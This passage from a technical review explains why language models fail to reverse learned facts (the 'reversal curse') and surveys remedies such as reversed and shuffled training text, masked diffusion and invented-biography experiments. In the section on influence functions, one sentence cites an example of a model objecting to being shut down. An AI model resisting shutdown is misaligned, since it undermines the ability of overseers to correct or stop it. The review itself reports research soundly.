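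Proofs about one-layer models may not carry over to deep networks, so Zhu, Huang and colleagues also trained models with GPT-2's architecture from scratch. Their artificial language had 800 tokens, and the training set contained 140 pairs in both orders and 60 in only one. After 3,000 passes through the data, a 24-layer model had learned the training sentences almost perfectly, but it gave the reversals missing from training no more probability than a uniform guess would. Models with 12 and 48 layers also failed, as did models with vocabularies from 20 to 2,000 tokens and entities up to three tokens long. The trained embeddings were nearly perpendicular, as the argument requires. Real names and descriptions are far more alike than these arbitrary tokens, and the experiments don't show whether that similarity would help a model learn the reversed order.

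### Word order in pretraining

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used influence functions to look for the same asymmetry in models that had learned from ordinary text. Retraining a model with one more copy of each passage would cost far too much, so the method estimates the effect from the finished weights, θ:

influence of passage z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

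Here f is the output of interest, usually the log-probability of some answer, and L is the loss on the passage. The matrix H is the curvature of the overall training loss, which describes how sharply that loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Influence is high when learning the passage and making the answer more likely require similar changes to the same weights. In the four-token model, learning "A then B" changes only row A, and the reverse question depends only on row B, so the influence is exactly zero.

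The team noticed that the passages with the most influence on "The first President of the United States was George Washington" mentioned the office before the name. To test whether the order mattered, they wrote passages about invented subjects. In one test, the model had to complete "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" with the name Zorald Pfaff. A reworded passage kept its high influence as long as the name came after the office. When the name came first, influence fell sharply, and deleting the office from the reversed passage made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the string "Zorald Pfaff" alone. Passages about an invented substance, gleem, gave the same result.

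Grosse and colleagues slightly overstate their results in the abstract, where they write that influence falls to near zero when key phrases change places. The influence due to the relation between the phrases disappears, but some due to the answer's own words remains. For translation from English to Mandarin, they report that swapping the languages reduced influence at least tenfold, but in the example they print, it fell only about fourfold, from 0.116 to 0.030. A passage with the Mandarin alone scored 0.020, so the English had contributed little to the remaining influence.

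The order effect persisted in models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion weights. Even the largest gained almost nothing from a sentence with its two halves swapped, although other patterns of influence changed with size. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary of the work, gives the example of a model that objected to being shut down. At 810 million weights, the most influential passages only shared phrases with the objection, such as "continue existing". At 52 billion, they were about survival and humanlike emotions in AIs. English passages also gained influence over the same answer in Korean and Turkish as the models grew.

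Grosse and colleagues point out that the influence function method covers only small changes around the finished weights, so it could miss a reverse link that forms as a network reorganizes over long training. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly on most of their tasks, partly because changes in a model's weights do not reliably track changes in its behavior. The word-order result deserves more trust than most influence function findings because finetuning experiments that changed the training text directly also support it.

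### Training signal, storage or a missed pattern

According to the gradient argument, the failure comes from the training signal, which gives the model practice in only one direction. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for this view. GLM, which was trained to fill in blanks, correctly answered about 80% of one set of reverse questions, while Llama answered none correctly. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

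Another explanation concerns where the network stores the fact. A transformer processes its input from the lower layers upward and works out the details of its next prediction in the upper layers. Grosse and colleagues suggest that after training on "George Washington was the first President of the United States", the network has the name in its lower layers and the office in its upper ones. Answering the reverse question requires the office in the lower layers and the name in the upper ones. Because the layers have separate weights, an update to one does not update the other. On this account, a fact is a one-way key-value pair, like a phone book entry that is easy to find by name but very hard to find by number.

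Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested whether models that learn to reverse facts store each fact in a two-way form. They trained models to fill in hidden words, so that a model sometimes had to predict A with B in view. The better of two such methods reached 86.4% on reversed facts about the invented celebrities. When the training could hide anything except A, accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets tested. In the models that had succeeded, the internal state for a fact was far from the state for its reverse, and a simple classifier could not distinguish the step between the two from steps to certain other facts. The models had apparently learned a second entry for the reverse direction, although the classifier could detect only linear relationships and may have missed a more complicated link.

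These findings fit the storage account and the training-signal account equally well, and the two are hard to separate. Both are right if each direction needs its own stored entry and only training in that direction creates it.

Berglund and colleagues attribute the failure to models not learning that facts tend to appear in both orders, but this describes the problem more than it explains it. One possible explanation is that training rewards reversal within a document but not across documents. Berglund and colleagues give the example of a text that introduces Valentina Tereshkova as the first woman to travel to space, then begins the next sentence "As the first woman in space". A model that can reverse the first sentence will be better at predicting her name in the second, so training on such text gives it practice at reversing facts in its context. But the loss doesn't directly reward weight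 changes that would help the model predict a reversed sentence in a later document.

Training a model on many facts in both orders does not seem to be enough to teach it to reverse others. One of Coda-Forno and colleagues' datasets has 1,000 entities and 20 relations, and 99% of its facts appear in both orders. A small model trained on it by ordinary next-token prediction still scored near zero at reversing the other 1%.

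### Does the model know that "son" reverses "father"?

A model that has learned "A is the father of B" may be unable to reverse it simply because it hasn't learned how "father" and "son" are related. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, designed a test to separate this cause from the effect of word order.

They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on short paragraphs about groups of three invented people, covering family ties, friendships and jobs. In most groups, the text stated each relationship from both sides, for example "A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A". In 500 test groups, it stated only one side. The model then had to answer questions such as these:

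- "Who is the son of A?" requires knowing that "son" is the inverse of "father", but the answer, B, follows A as it did in training.
- "Who is the father of B?" uses the relation exactly as stated, but the model has to get from B to A.

With 2,000 training groups, the models at their best could work out a son the text never mentioned over 95% of the time, but could recall a father it did mention only about 50% of the time. The gap between forward and reverse questions was about as large for friendship, even though "friend" is its own inverse and the models had no second word to learn. The gap almost vanished for jobs, which the text stated in both orders ("chef is the job of A" and "A's occupation is chef").

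A score of 50% is still much better than the zeros in other tests, probably because the paragraphs contain some of the reverse order. Every sentence about two people puts A first, but these sentences are shuffled among others about B's friend and B's job. B's name will therefore often come before A's in the same paragraph, so the model gets some training in predicting A after B.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to left-to-right decoding, the way the model produces its answers. Their results on job questions suggest a narrower cause, the order of the training text. The model also decodes those answers from left to right, yet it does equally well in both directions. The study is also small and artificial. Most results come from single training runs, and the team did not measure the forward-reverse gap in any pretrained model.

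### An objective with no preferred direction

*Reversal Invariance* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025) argues that next-token training does not distinguish between directions of text, which seems to conflict with explaining the reversal curse by word order. According to the paper's main theorem, a collection of text and the same collection written backwards pose the same training problem, apart from a relabeling of the tokens and their positions.

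Sahasrabudhe's theorem is compatible with the reversal curse because the theorem compares two models with opposite training texts, whereas the reversal curse is about a single model that has to answer in both directions. In the four-token model, training on "A then B" fills in row A and training on "B then A" fills in row B, and the two are equally hard. But training on only one order leaves the other row unfilled.

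The theorem also proves less than it appears to, because its proof reverses both the text and the mask that controls which tokens the network can see. The two reversals cancel out, so the network still reads the original text in its original order. An ordinary left-to-right model would have to make different predictions on the reversed text. For example, if a corpus contains "A B" and "A C" equally often, the second token is equally likely to be B or C. When the text is reversed, the second token is always A, and the uncertainty moves to the first. By the chain rule, the lowest achievable total loss is the same in both orders, but it is divided differently between the steps. Sahasrabudhe offers no experiments, but the argument helps clarify what "order bias" can mean here, namely that the model favors whichever order its training text uses.

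### What the diagnoses imply for larger models

If the training signal causes the failure, adding weights should not help. Even in a table with a million rows, training on "A then B" never changes row B. The simplified model with shared weights predicts that the failure will get slightly worse with size, because the spillover shrinks in proportion to 1/d, where d is the embedding width. However, this prediction assumes random embeddings, which real models don't have.

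More training text can help only with facts that it states in the missing order. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that the problem persists even with trillions of tokens because of Zipf's law, under which a few items account for most mentions and the great majority are rare. A fact that appears only a few times may well appear in only one order.

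Under the storage diagnosis, too, a larger model should have the same problem, but architecture matters more. Grosse and colleagues' argument might not apply to a network that used the same weights in its lower and upper layers, though it would still apply to one that simply had more layers.

Only the missed-pattern diagnosis gives much reason to think that larger models could overcome the reversal curse. Larger models pick up subtler regularities, and this could eventually be one of them. GPT-3 models spanning a 500-fold range of sizes showed no trend, which counts against the idea but doesn't rule it out, because some abilities appear suddenly. Zhu, Liu and colleagues continued training a pretrained GPT-2 on their paragraphs and tested whether it could reverse relationships stated in the prompt. Accuracy was below 40% with 30,000 training groups and about 99% with 50,000. But the improvement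 came from more data, with the model's size unchanged, and the test involved relationships in the prompt rather than facts learned in training.

In the same study, size appeared to help in one case. With 50,000 training groups, deeper models recalled relationships between people better, and the gains continued past 30 layers. But the researchers do not report whether the gap between forward and reverse questions narrowed. The shuffled paragraphs had also given the models some practice in the reverse order. Berglund and colleagues prevented this by putting each invented fact in a separate document.

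## Changes to data and training that restore the reverse direction

If models fail reverse questions because ordinary training never makes them predict A from B, adding that prediction should fix the failure. Researchers have tried several remedies, each of which also tests this explanation. Some have the model practice naming Daphne Barrington from a description of her film. Others train it only in the other direction and try to get it to infer her name. Only success with the second kind would show that a model can reverse a fact, because a model trained in both directions may have learned two separate facts.

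### Reversed and shuffled text

The simplest remedy changes only the training text. Golovneva and colleagues trained models on each passage both as written and backwards. Reversing a text word by word turns "to Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary to". A second version keeps each name intact, giving "Mary Lee Pfeiffer to". A third cuts the text into chunks of random length and reverses the order of the chunks.

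After ordinary finetuning on the invented celebrities, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 could not name a person from their description if the name had come first in training. Adding reversed text that kept names intact raised its accuracy to 89.7%, and adding text with chunks in reverse order raised it to 99.0%. Producing a description from a name was harder. When the description had come first in training, keeping names intact raised accuracy only from 4% to 6%, probably because the method still scrambled the descriptions. Using chunks of up to 25 tokens, which can hold a whole description, raised it to 70%.

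A test with 100,000 invented biographies shows how narrowly the models learned. Each biography began with a person's name and gave six details, such as a birth date. The models then had to supply the name:

| Training text | Full name from all six details | Last name from all six details | Full name from birth date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Plus word-by-word reversal | 0.0% | 99.3% | 0.0% |
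| Plus reversal with names intact | 99.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

The models learned little beyond the particular predictions in the rewritten text. Word-by-word reversal puts the last name before the first, so the model learned to predict the last name directly from the details. When reversal kept names intact, the model learned to predict the last name only after the first. Neither method helped when the question gave only the birth date, because in a reversed biography the name comes only after all the details.

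Golovneva and colleagues also tried reversal in pretraining, using a model with 1.4 billion weights. One version was trained on a trillion tokens both forwards and reversed, mostly word by word, and another on two trillion tokens forwards only. Given a parent's name and ten attempts to name their celebrity child, the first succeeded 10.4% of the time and the second 3.9%. The first did slightly worse on standard benchmarks, averaging 47.6% against 49.4%. That gap seems to come from training on a smaller amount of distinct text, since a model trained on the same trillion tokens forwards only scored 47.5%.

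In *Mitigating Reversal Curse in Large Language Models via Semantic-aware Permutation Training*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) first checked that the obstacle was word order rather than a new relation word. They finetuned a 7-billion-weight Llama on real celebrities and their parents, using sentences of the form "A's father is B". The model answered "Whose child is A?" correctly 92% of the time, although the training sentences never used the word "child". It answered "Who is B's child?" correctly only 6% of the time.

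Worked examples of written reasoning did not help. Guo and colleagues showed the model how to restate a fact as it had appeared in training and then reverse it, for example by writing that C's father is D and then that C is D's child. But this reasoning starts with C, the name the question asks for, so the model has to reverse the fact before it can write the first word. Gemini's search through the invented celebrities worked better because it could start from any name and check it.

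Guo and colleagues then had another language model divide each training sentence into meaningful phrases. They trained on the phrases in their original, reversed or random order, each a third of the time. Accuracy on "Who is B's child?" rose from 6% to 95%, whereas reversing the text token by token had raised it only to 11%. On answer-first instructions, accuracy rose from 3% to 87%, though accuracy in the trained direction fell from 100% to 90%. Dividing the sentences into fixed-length chunks of up to five words gave at most 52% accuracy on these instructions. Evidently, a name or phrase has to stay intact during the shuffling for the model to produce it later.

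### Filling in blanks

Hiding some of the words during training also lets a model practice predicting earlier words from later ones without any change in word order. Masked diffusion language models are trained on text with a random share of its tokens hidden, and they predict the missing tokens from the words on both sides. When the training sentence is "A is B", such a model is sometimes given "[blank] is B" and must predict A. To generate text, it starts from a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps.

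That practice does not fully explain success on reverse questions, as Jeon and colleagues point out. In training, the blank comes before B, whereas a reverse question such as "B is [blank]" puts it after. They analyzed a one-layer model to find out why the first should help with the second. The model's score for A at a blank in position i is

score(A) = Σₖ αᵢₖ · Y[A, xₖ]

Here xₖ is the token at position k, αᵢₖ is the attention weight from the blank to that token, and Y[A, B] measures how strongly the presence of B favors A. Training on "[blank] is B" raises Y[A, B], and the model uses the same value to fill the blank in "B is [blank]". Left-to-right training on "A is B" raises only Y[B, A], as in the four-token model.

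The two blanks can share Y[A, B] only if a token's position affects the attention it receives and not the evidence it provides. Most current models encode position this way, but some older designs add position to the token's embedding, which ties the evidence to a particular place. Jeon and colleagues tested the idea by changing only the position encoding of a one-layer diffusion model. With ten-token sequences, reverse accuracy was 11.5% for the older design and 43.1% for RoPE, the most common current encoding. It was 99.8% for ALiBi, which only adds a distance bias to the attention scores. Forward accuracy was at least 98% for all three. A one-layer left-to-right model scored zero in reverse. The diffusion models had the same objective and data, so the objective alone cannot explain how well they reversed.

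Jeon and colleagues also finetuned larger models on facts in one order and tested them in the other. They used three datasets, including one of real parents and children and another, T-REx, of entities with a relation and a description. Reverse accuracy on those two was as follows:

| Model | Parent first in training | Child first in training | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B (diffusion) | 48.3% | 43.7% | 81.5% |
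| Dream 7B (diffusion) | 50.0% | 54.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% | 6.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.5% | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Some of the correct answers about real families may come from pretraining, but the diffusion models' advantage is large on both datasets. Dream's developers built it from a left-to-right model, and Jeon and colleagues suggest this as a reason its results are less even.

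Diffusion models can still fail badly on reversed questions. In *DiffER*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained LLaDA on "A's parent is B", then finetuned it to answer questions. It answered "Who is A's parent?" correctly 92.0% of the time, but "Who is B's child?" only 46.7% and "Whose parent is B?" only 24.9%. However, it scored only 24.5% on "Whose child is A?", which keeps the trained order. Much of its difficulty was therefore with unfamiliar wording, which had little effect on the Llama model that Guo and colleagues tested. The failure of reversal was clearer for companies and their chief executives, where LLaDA scored 77.8% on a reworded forward question and below 0.4% on both reverse questions.

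The way He and colleagues trained LLaDA may have contributed. The model went through the facts only three times with random words hidden, then through the practice questions 50 times with only the answer hidden, so most of its practice ran in one direction. That can't explain why it did better on families than on companies, since the procedure was the same for both.

He et al. blame the failures partly on the model filling in names piece by piece, as when LLaDA turned "Schermerhorn" into "Bhermerhorn". Their remedy is to hide whole names at once, state 200 of the facts in both directions, and train the model to name inverse relations. Accuracy on "Who is B's child?" rose only from 46.7% to 49.8%, and the best reverse score on companies was still only 3.5%, so broken names are evidently not the main problem. He et al. nonetheless describe the improvement as substantial.

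### Two stored entries for one fact

A model that answers in both directions might store one fact that it can retrieve in either direction, or two entries that it learned separately. Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for evidence of each in two models that had learned to reverse facts by filling in hidden words. One was BERT-Large, an older model with 340 million weights that reads text in both directions, and the other was the 4-billion-weight Gemma 3, which predicts from left to right. For Gemma, they used a method from *Closing the Data-Efficiency Gap Between Autoregressive and Masked Diffusion LLMs* (Pan, Hahami and colleagues, 2025), which puts a copy of the sentence with words hidden before the complete sentence and trains the model to predict only the complete one. After "[blank] is B", the model has to write "A is B", so it predicts A with B already to its left.

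BERT reversed 86.4% of the celebrity facts and 60.2% of comparisons between nonsense words, while Gemma reversed 45.0% and 16.7%. Reverse accuracy fell to zero when training never hid A. Similarly, a fill-in model trained on "A is B" without ever having to fill in B scored 0% at completing "A is [blank]", although B was visible in every training example. The model learned to produce only the words it had to predict during training. Coda-Forno and colleagues note that developers often finetune chat models to predict only the answer, which could make the content of the questions similarly hard for the models to produce.

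To see how the successful models stored their facts, the team recorded each model's internal state just before it supplied the missing name, both for a forward question and for its reverse. They then measured the angle between the two states across 20 facts. The states were far apart in both kinds of model. In the left-to-right model, the forward fact was closer to other facts about A than to its own reverse. In the fill-in model, it was about as far from its reverse as from an unrelated fact. For comparison, the fill-in model's states for a single fact with the name hidden and with it visible were much closer together.

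This measurement is weaker evidence than it seems. One state leads to answer B and the other to answer A, and the questions mention different names, so the two states could be far apart even if the network used the same stored record to produce both.

The team's second probe tested whether the difference between a model's internal states for a fact and its reverse is the same for every fact. Some relations between words are consistent in this way. For example, subtracting the embedding of "man" from that of "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "queen". Coda-Forno and colleagues subtracted the state for each reversed fact from the state for the original, then trained a simple classifier to tell these differences from the differences between two separate facts. In the left-to-right model, the classifier did no better than chance when the other fact was unrelated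 or involved the same relation. In the fill-in model, it did poorly mainly when the other fact was about the same entity, which suggests that this model organized its facts more by entity.

The classifier can detect only linear relationships, and it can't show which weights produce the answer. A more direct test would be to edit the forward fact in the weights and check whether the reverse answer also changes. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which editing a left-to-right model changed its forward answer but not its reverse answer. The paper's own editing method for diffusion models makes each change from both sides. These findings fit the idea that the two directions are stored as separate entries, but nobody appears to have run this test on the models that Coda-Forno and colleagues probed.

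The successful models had learned more than a loose association between two names. After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", they never completed "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp". They had also learned to fill a blank before the second name and transferred this to a blank after it, in a sentence with the inverse relation. Coda-Forno and colleagues accept that one could call this generalization, regardless of how the network stores the facts.

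Their conclusion is consistent with the shared storage that Jeon and colleagues describe. In the one-layer analysis, the model uses one number, Y[A, B], for every question that gives B and asks for A, wherever the blank is. It uses a different number, Y[B, A], for questions that give A and ask for B. Hiding words at random trains both. If training never hid A, nothing would raise Y[A, B] and the model should fail on questions that ask for A, which is what Coda-Forno and colleagues found. Masked training therefore teaches the model to predict A from B, and the model generalizes only in applying that prediction to a new word order.

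### Inferring the direction without practicing it

The Identity Bridge comes closer to inference, because no training example asks for A with B in view. Ma and colleagues invented 100 married couples by pairing names at random and finetuned Llama 3.2 1B on three kinds of question:

| Question | Answer | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| The name of Alice's husband is? | Bob | 6 |
| The wife of Alice's husband is? | Alice | 1 |
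| The name of Bob is? | Bob | 1 |

When asked "The wife of Bob is?", the model named the right wife about half the time, averaged over three runs. It almost never did so when trained only on who each woman's husband was. Results were similar for parents and children. The exact wording was essential. When the plainer sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" replaced the one about Alice's husband's wife, the model never learned the reverse direction and ended up answering about 60% of the time that Bob's wife was Bob.

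The proof concerns a one-layer model, in which the plainer sentences are enough. It uses the same preference for small weights that explained the failure. For one couple, suppose for simplicity that each trained association needs a score of 1:

| Given | Score for Alice | Score for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | x | 1 |

The marriage sets the score at top right, and the sentences about names set the two on the diagonal. Nothing in the training data sets x, the score that the reverse question needs. The relevant measure of size is the nuclear norm, which tends to be small when the rows of a table resemble each other. For this table, with x no greater than 1, it equals

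√(4 + (1 − x)²)

and is smallest when x = 1, which makes the two rows identical. Without the sentences about names, the smallest solution has x = 0. A sentence that tells the model nothing new can thus create the reverse link by changing which solution is smallest.

With x = 1, Bob's row gives equal weight to Alice and Bob, so the answer depends on the word "wife". In the proof, "wife" breaks the tie because Ma and colleagues give "husband" and "wife" exactly opposite embeddings. Nothing guarantees this in a real model, which may be why Llama so often answered that Bob's wife was Bob.

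Whether the model infers the reverse fact or is effectively given it depends on how it reads "the wife of Alice's husband". If it works out that Alice's husband is Bob, the sentence states that Bob's wife is Alice without naming Bob. The model still has to infer that "Alice's husband" refers to Bob. But someone who already knows that "wife" is the inverse of "husband" has to write such a sentence for every fact.

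The method is also fragile. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were single-token numbers, about 50% for two-token names and 10% for three-token names. It also depended on weight decay, a setting that pulls weights toward zero during training. Accuracy was 12% with weight decay at 0.15, 55% at 0.30 and 33% at 0.45.

Wang and Sun (2026), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, change the model instead of adding sentences for each fact. In cognitive science, the binding problem is how a mind or network joins separate pieces of information into one concept. Wang and Sun argue that transformers do this badly for two reasons. A transformer may represent the same person inconsistently, for example as the subject of a sentence and as the answer. It also entangles the representations of different concepts, so learning about one can disturb another.

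Wang and Sun's design builds on the joint-embedding predictive architecture, which trains a network to predict an internal representation of the missing content instead of its exact words. If the network uses the same representation for Bob when he appears in the input and when he is what it must predict, what it learns in one role can carry over to the other. Wang and Sun report that the design overcomes the reversal curse without specially rewritten data and without giving the network access to later words. Memory layers that keep concepts separate improved it further. Coda-Forno and colleagues did not find this kind of link between the two directions in models trained to predict hidden words. Because the design requires a different kind of network, it does not show that existing language models can be taught to infer reversed facts.

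No published experiment appears to have tried any of these remedies on a model close to the current frontier. The largest models in the finetuning studies have about 8 billion parameters. Supplying the reverse direction should keep working in larger models, since training on reversed chunks raised the accuracy of naming celebrities to 96.3% at 1.4 billion parameters and 99.0% at 7 billion. The effect of size on inference is harder to predict, because Ma and colleagues tested their recipe on only one size of Llama.

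## Invented biographies: classifying, comparing and searching stored facts

A model may be unable to classify or compare facts it has learned, as well as to reverse them. Someone who knows a friend's date of birth can also say which year she was born in, whether the month was even-numbered, and whether she is older than somebody else. To test how well language models can do the same, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each six-sentence biography gives a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and the employer's city. The details are random, except that the employer determines the employer's city.

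### Memorized but out of reach

In the simplest version, every person had one biography, and the six details always came in the same order. A model of 124 million weights memorized this text almost perfectly. The team then finetuned it on questions such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" for half of the people and tested it on the other half. The model answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly on average, and even this overstates its ability to recall the facts. It did best on birth dates (33%), which always came straight after the name, and giving the answer "New York" to every question about the employer's city would score 13.7% on those questions. A model of 682 million weights trained for 1,350 passes through the biographies also failed.

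Changing the pretraining text made a large difference:

| Biographies of each person | Accuracy on the other half |
|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, with its sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, all in the standard order | 41% |
| The same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

When a model predicts a person's employer, it can use everything earlier in the biography. If the text never varies, the birth date, city and university identify the person as well as the name does, so the model doesn't have to rely on the name. Allen-Zhu and Li checked this with probes, simple classifiers trained to read a detail from a network's internal state. When each person had one biography, the probe for the employer scored about 2% until the word just before the employer, where it jumped to almost 100%. When each person had five biographies,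 worded differently and with the details shuffled, the probe scored almost 100% before the model had read any of the details. A question contains only the name, so a model trained on one biography per person lacks the cues it learned to use.

Not every person in the training data needs five biographies. When the team added another 100,000 people with five biographies each and finetuned only on questions about them, accuracy on the original group rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, though the text about that group had not changed. General text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect. Putting the practice questions into pretraining also helped. With one biography per person, a model trained on biographies and questions together correctly answered 86.6% of questions about people whose questions it had never seen.

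### Retrieving part of a fact

Part 3.2 of the same series, also by Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), studies four operations: retrieval, classification, comparison and inverse search. To rule out poor recall as the cause of failures in classification and comparison, they used models pretrained on five shuffled wordings. These models answer simple retrieval questions, such as "What is the birth date of Anya Briar Forger?", almost perfectly.

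Retrieving part of a fact can be harder than retrieving all of it. A model may correctly answer "October 2, 1996" and still fail when asked for the birth year alone. The name comes first in both the text and the question, so this is not a reversal. But the biographies always write the month, then the day, then the year, so training raises P(year | name, month, day), while the question depends on P(year | name). When a model gives the full date, the month and day are already in its context before it produces the year. Shuffling the sentences doesn't help, because it doesn't change the order within the date. The models could give the month, which comes first, nearly every time, but the day alone only 82.3% of the time.

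The same thing can happen with two separate facts. When every biography named the employer before the employer's city, models could give the employer and then the city, but they did much worse when asked for the city first. Shuffling the order of the facts in the biographies removed the problem.

### Judging and comparing

For classification, a typical question was "Was Anya Briar Forger born in an even month?" For comparison, the models had to say whether one person was born in a later month than another. Allen-Zhu and Li also gave each of the 100 majors an arbitrary "luckiness" from 0 to 99 and asked about that. They finetuned the models on questions about some of the people and tested them on others, either directly or after the model had written out the relevant month or major:

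| Question | Guessing | Direct, 10,000 people in training | Direct, 50,000 people | Fact written first, 50,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even birth month? | 50.0% | 75.9% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Later birth month? | 54.2% | 65.4% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Luckiness of major, modulo 5 | 20.0% | 23.6% | 31.6% | 99.3% |
| Luckier major? | 50.5% | 52.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| Difference in luckiness | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

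Allen-Zhu and Li say that models fail at these tasks without a chain of thought, but for birth months it would be fairer to say that they learn very inefficiently. A model that already knew everyone's birth month needed examples from tens of thousands of people to reliably apply the rule for even months, which has only twelve cases. The questions about majors come closer to outright failure, yet the models could learn to state a major's luckiness as a number from 0 to 99 with 91.7% accuracy. Perhaps that is easier because each major has its own number, whereas twenty unrelated majors share each remainder modulo 5.

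A larger experiment used a model about 5.5 times the size, five million biographies, and finetuning data covering up to 2.5 million people. According to the paper's text, comparing majors was barely better than guessing even at this scale, but the paper's results show about 70% accuracy, and only subtraction stayed near chance.

Writing the fact first works because it splits the task into two steps the model can do: recalling the birth month and judging whether it is even. With 10,000 people in training, the model wrote the correct month 91.0% of the time. If it always classified correct months correctly and was right half the time when it wrote the wrong month, it would answer 91.0% + 9.0% × 0.5 = 95.5% of the even-month questions correctly. It scored 94.2%, which suggests that most of its errors came from recalling the wrong month.

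The benefit disappears when the model answers without first writing out the facts. Models that practiced with written facts half of the time were hardly better at answering directly, scoring 55.0% instead of 53.9% when asked which major was luckier. Meaningless filler before the answer made no noticeable difference either, so the benefit came from the content of the written words. *Thinking to Recall*, by contrast, studied much larger models and attributes part of the gain from reasoning to the extra computation alone.

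### Searching by attribute

An inverse search means identifying a person from their details, as in "Give me the full name of the person born on October 2, 1996." With 67,200 possible dates and 100,000 people, many people share a birth date, so even a model that found every match and picked one would be right only about half the time. The models scored almost zero, even on the easiest version, where the prompt included all six details and the model had to give only a first name.

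Accuracy on reversed questions stayed near zero even with five shuffled wordings of each biography, larger models or more people. Including the reversed questions for half of the people in pretraining also left accuracy near zero for the other half, although the same approach had worked well for forward questions. Accuracy improved only when the biographies gave some details before the name.

A chain of thought helps with the even-month question because the prompt supplies the name. In an inverse search, the name is what the model has to find, so a chain of thought alone can't get the search started. The model could try names one by one, as Gemini did with 120 invented celebrities, but this is impractical with 100,000.

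Text that comes with an index is an exception. Allen-Zhu and Li found that GPT-4 could produce the Bible verse before a given one by writing the verse's number, subtracting one, and recalling the verse with the new number. Bible references appear online both before and after the verses they label, so the model had learned to go from verse to number as well as from number to verse. They suggest adding line numbers to other important documents for the same reason.

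### GPT-4 and its successors

The tests on deployed models date from June to September 2023. Allen-Zhu and Li took 4,779 people from Wikipedia whose birth dates GPT-3.5 knew. GPT-4 could give the dates 99% of the time. The results without written reasoning, some of which appear only in the conference version of *Physics of Language Models* by Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), were as follows:

| Question to GPT-4 | Accuracy |
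|---|---|
| Was this person born in an even month? | 50.7% |
| Which of two people was born earlier? (any pair) | 81.6% |
| The same, both born 1900–1950 | 71.1% |
| The same, both born 1900–1910 | 52.3% |
| Who was born on this date, in this city, with this occupation? | 42% |

Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that GPT-4 did worse on the narrower ranges because its training data contained fewer relevant examples. A simpler possibility is that GPT-4 had learned only roughly when people lived, which is enough to separate Newton from Einstein but not two people born in the same decade. The 42% for inverse search is far above the zero in the controlled tests, but web pages also list people by birthday, so some of those answers may not have required a reversal. Novels offer a cleaner test because their sentences have a fixed order. GPT-4 supplied the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9% of the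 time and the previous one 0.8% of the time.

As of October 1, 2024, GPT-4o and the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1 still gave wrong answers to sample questions of all three kinds. Allen-Zhu and Li add that Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 also failed on the same examples, but they give no accuracy figures for any of these models. These few failures show that the weakness persists but give little indication of how common it is.

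*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) comes closest to repeating the comparison test. It asked pretrained models to compare real entities on ten numerical attributes. The models often stated both numbers accurately enough to identify the right entity and then chose the wrong one. The smallest models did barely better than chance, but accuracy rose with size. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the tests for all four operations on the leading models of late 2026. Those models have become better at combining two facts without writing out intermediate steps, and judging a birth month is a similar task, so the GPT-4 figures probably don't reflect how well they would do.

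Written reasoning helps today's models with single facts more on some questions than on others. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compared 30 pairs of models with and without reasoning and found an average gain of only 2.3 percentage points. The effect ranged from a gain of 17.3 points to a loss of 11.0, largely because some models refused more questions when reasoning. The gains were largest on moderately hard questions and vanished on the hardest. An average can also mislead because the benefit depends on whether a model has stored the fact. Calderon and colleagues found that in models designed to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of facts that the models had stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of those they had not stored.

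### Learning how to answer before learning the facts

A model that fails a question may have learned the fact badly, or it may have learned the fact well but not how to retrieve it for that kind of question. Ordinary finetuning teaches the fact and its retrieval at the same time. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) separated the two by training in two stages.

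The experiment used two copies of Pythia, an open model with 410 million weights, and 1,000 invented countries and capitals. In the first stage, one copy was trained on these facts only as statements ("The capital of A is B."). The other was trained on them in five forms, including a question, a line of dialogue and an entry such as "Capital of A: B." In the second stage, both copies were trained identically on 1,000 new capitals, all given as statements. Any difference in how they answered questions about the new capitals must come from the first stage.

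| Prompt about a new capital | First stage: statements only | First stage: five forms |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| "- Capital of X:" | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| "The capital of X:" | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| "X capital:" | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| "X's capital is" | 3.9% | 16.5% |

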